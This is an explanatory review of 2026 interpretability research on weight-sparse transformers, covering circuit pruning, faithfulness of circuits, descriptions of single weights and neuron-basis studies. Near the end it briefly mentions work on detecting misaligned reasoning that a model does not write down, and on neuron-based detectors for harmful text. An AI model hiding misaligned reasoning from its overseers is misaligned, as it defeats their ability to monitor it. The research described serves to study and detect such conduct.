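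A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each position in the list is called a channel, and most of the models had 2,048 channels. A neuron in an ordinary (dense) network reads from all of them, but one in a sparse network reads from only a few. Spreading a concept over many neurons and channels would use up scarce connections, so training tends to keep it in one place.

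The network kept one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise which tokens often follow each other. The table is easy to understand, but a complete explanation would have to include it.

### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that can perform the task without the rest of the network. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention mechanism, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of the 2,048 channels. They found each circuit by pruning:

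1. Give every node a switch, with the same setting for all prompts and tokens.
2. Freeze each switched-off node at its average activation over the training text.
3. Train the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. Keep the smallest circuit whose loss on the task is at most 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token.

A frozen node carries no information about the current prompt, but it still makes its usual contribution to later layers. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges.

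Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary Python code. Freezing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task, so by this test the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

Making a model of a given size sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions, whereas making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. The main drawback is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense one. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing the benefit, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

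### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. In a later layer, an attention mechanism uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

Attention weights each earlier token in proportion to e raised to a score. Suppose the score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 88%, of the total weight. If the second neuron's value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the copied number is +0.88 or −0.88, and its sign determines which mark the model writes.

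This explains the quotation task in terms of individual weights. However, the circuit's two central neurons and two central attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. The task does not show what the other 32 do. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the whole training distribution, only some had a single meaning.

### A circuit that predicted a failure

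In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket if it is flat and with two if it is nested. One attention mechanism detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second produces two closing brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the average falls as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model closes both flat and nested lists correctly. But if the nested list grows until the text has 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the model is likely to mistake it for a flat list.

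Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full, unpruned network, and the network failed on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The model would have appeared to count correctly in a test on short lists, but the researchers knew from the circuit where to look for errors.

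The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 59 other components with another 1,217 edges. They think this circuit would be difficult to trace without prompts chosen for the task. They studied only three of the 20 tasks in this detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day on each.

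### Circuits that the network doesn't use

A circuit can perform its task well and still misrepresent the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits usually have fewer nodes than a dense model's. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, which required it to continue a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes reached over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned such a rule. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten nodes.

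In a second test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The correct rule is to match the gender of the first name. If the two names always differ in gender, choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name works just as well. Drori pruned the model 100 times on sentences whose names differed in gender, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it must have been using the first rule.

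Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. The experiments set switched-off nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages. Drori now thinks averages might have been more faithful, but the circuits found that way need about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. A reader who works on a related method suggests a stricter test, in which the circuit must still work when an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to switch off.

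Part of the problem is that transformers rescale their activations to a standard size. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, limited this amplification and compared circuits that reproduced their networks equally well. The networks were image classifiers with 70% or 90% of their weights removed after ordinary training. The circuit for recognising one kind of object, such as an alligator, contained about 15% of the dense network's 74,160 nodes. Circuits in the pruned networks were slightly larger, although the weights had become more modular.

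The pruned networks' circuits looked three to nine times smaller when counted in weights, but only because the networks had fewer weights everywhere. Gao and colleagues' 16-fold reduction is also a count of edges, so some of it may have the same cause. Drori's comparison counted nodes and still mostly favoured sparse models, but it relied on a pruning method that Drori later criticised. Zhang's networks were also far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' and were made sparse only after training. Zhang's results show that removing weights from a trained network doesn't necessarily simplify its decisions.

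### One description for each weight

Even a perfectly faithful circuit covers only the chosen task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to describe single weights across the whole training distribution. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write a short Python function to detect those places. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

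To score a function f, let C be the normal loss and D the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. Let C_f be the loss when the weight is active only where f applies, and C_not-f the loss when it is active only where f does not apply. Then

recovery = 1 − (C_f − C)/D, inverse = 1 − (C_not-f − C)/D,

and the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 100 units. If restoring it only where f applies leaves the loss 10 units too high, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 85 units too high, inverse is 0.15, and the score is 0.85. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and f applies to no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a weight could pass with a vague function that applies to nearly every token.

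The strictest version of the test repeats the scoring on ten text samples that were not used to write the function. The average score must reach the threshold and be reliably distinguishable from noise.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on other text | Passes the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
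| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The percentages refer to samples of nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match the strict results.)

Sparse training helps, and the advantage grows as the test gets stricter. About a quarter of the weights whose removal most changes the loss in sparse models pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that, in a neuron that responds to numbers, different input weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, which a description of the neuron alone would have missed.

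### What the other weights mean for a complete explanation

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models can be explained if we include the zeros. In a network with 100,000 weights, of which 99% are zero, a 15% pass rate among the nonzero weights would leave only 850 weights without a description, but these would be 85% of the weights that can affect the output.

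Some of the unexplained weights probably have a simple role that the method can't express. The functions mostly use the current token and one or two neighbours, so they can't describe a weight that matters only inside an open string. Pass rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions. Better descriptions might therefore cover many more weights.

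The descriptions that pass are also incomplete, because they specify when a weight matters but not what it does there. For example, we may know that a weight matters at the word "import" without knowing which next tokens it makes more likely. A description that scores 0.75 can also miss places where up to a quarter of the weight's effect occurs. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may change very little, so testing weights one at a time can underestimate both.

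A weight that an explanation leaves out may have a tiny average effect but still determine the next token on a rare prompt, and many tiny effects may add up. To prove something about every input, we would have to bound the combined effect of all the omitted weights. Unexplained effects like these weakened the compact proofs about small transformers.

Length is also a problem. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits. For ten million nonzero weights, that is about 14 megabytes, not including the weights' values.

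### Neurons in ordinary networks

Gao and colleagues started from the common view that neurons in dense networks mix unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns. Several studies from 2026 suggest that this view is too pessimistic about neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and spread to neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata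 presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the token "John" in response to both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, so two seemingly unrelated inputs have the same effect on the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Individual facts usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

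In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent activations using a few active features. They found that neurons were just as sparse, and that they could trace circuits through neurons without training anything new.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, made on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to judge which passages would activate each neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. When the second model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, the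 simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions are informative, but the simulations leave about a quarter of that damage, so they can't replace the neurons in a complete explanation. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons do mix unrelated roles.

A network with clear neurons can still need many of them to choose each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A list of these neurons would cover the choice of only one token.

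### Clear neurons with unclear connections

The figure of 90% for neurons isn't directly comparable with the 0.4 or 1.5% for weights in dense models, because the studies used different models and tests. The figures also don't necessarily conflict, since a network can have understandable neurons but confusing connections between them.

Neurons in different layers pass signals through the channels, and there are fewer channels than concepts to transmit. Suppose three concepts share two channels, represented by three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A neuron that reads the first concept then also picks up each of the others with strength −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. These unwanted links look like part of the computation, even if the concepts never occur together.

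In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such links interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model. They trained a one-layer transformer to study how strongly each link affects the output and whether it helps. If researchers could identify these weights reliably, they might delete them from a dense network and recover the sparse one underneath. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) likewise expects concepts to overlap in the channels but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise.

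### Is special training needed?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary networks are often good enough for describing what individual neurons do. Sparse training still makes the connections between neurons easier to follow but, like distillation, it produces a new policy instead of explaining an existing one.

Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to a dense one by training the sparse model alongside it. Simple maps, which they call bridges, translate the activations of each model into those of the other after every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change in a second test, about when to write a colon, had a weaker effect. This is preliminary evidence that the two models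 share some mechanisms.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros, which avoids training a second model. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. On models with up to 27 billion parameters, this produced circuits with fewer edges than other methods whose replacements were equally accurate, and it needed less than 1% as much data. Most of the tests replaced only one matrix. Replacing all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 required retraining the nonzero values to stop errors from building up. In both cases, the explanation leaves out the remainder W − AB, which is part of the original network.

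Methods of this kind can also reproduce a network's outputs through a different computation from the network's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines a popular tool that replaces a network's neurons with more readable features. In a small logical network whose workings were known, the tool could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. The outputs matched, but the explanation did not show the intermediate steps.

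None of the studies here explains a whole language model, sparse or dense. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. They suggest training bridged sparse models only on narrow, important kinds of text, such as text involving deception. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models fully into understandable components. It now focuses more on near-term safety work, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

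Partial explanations can already be useful for this kind of work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons that respond to harmful text and used them as detectors without further training. These detectors generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
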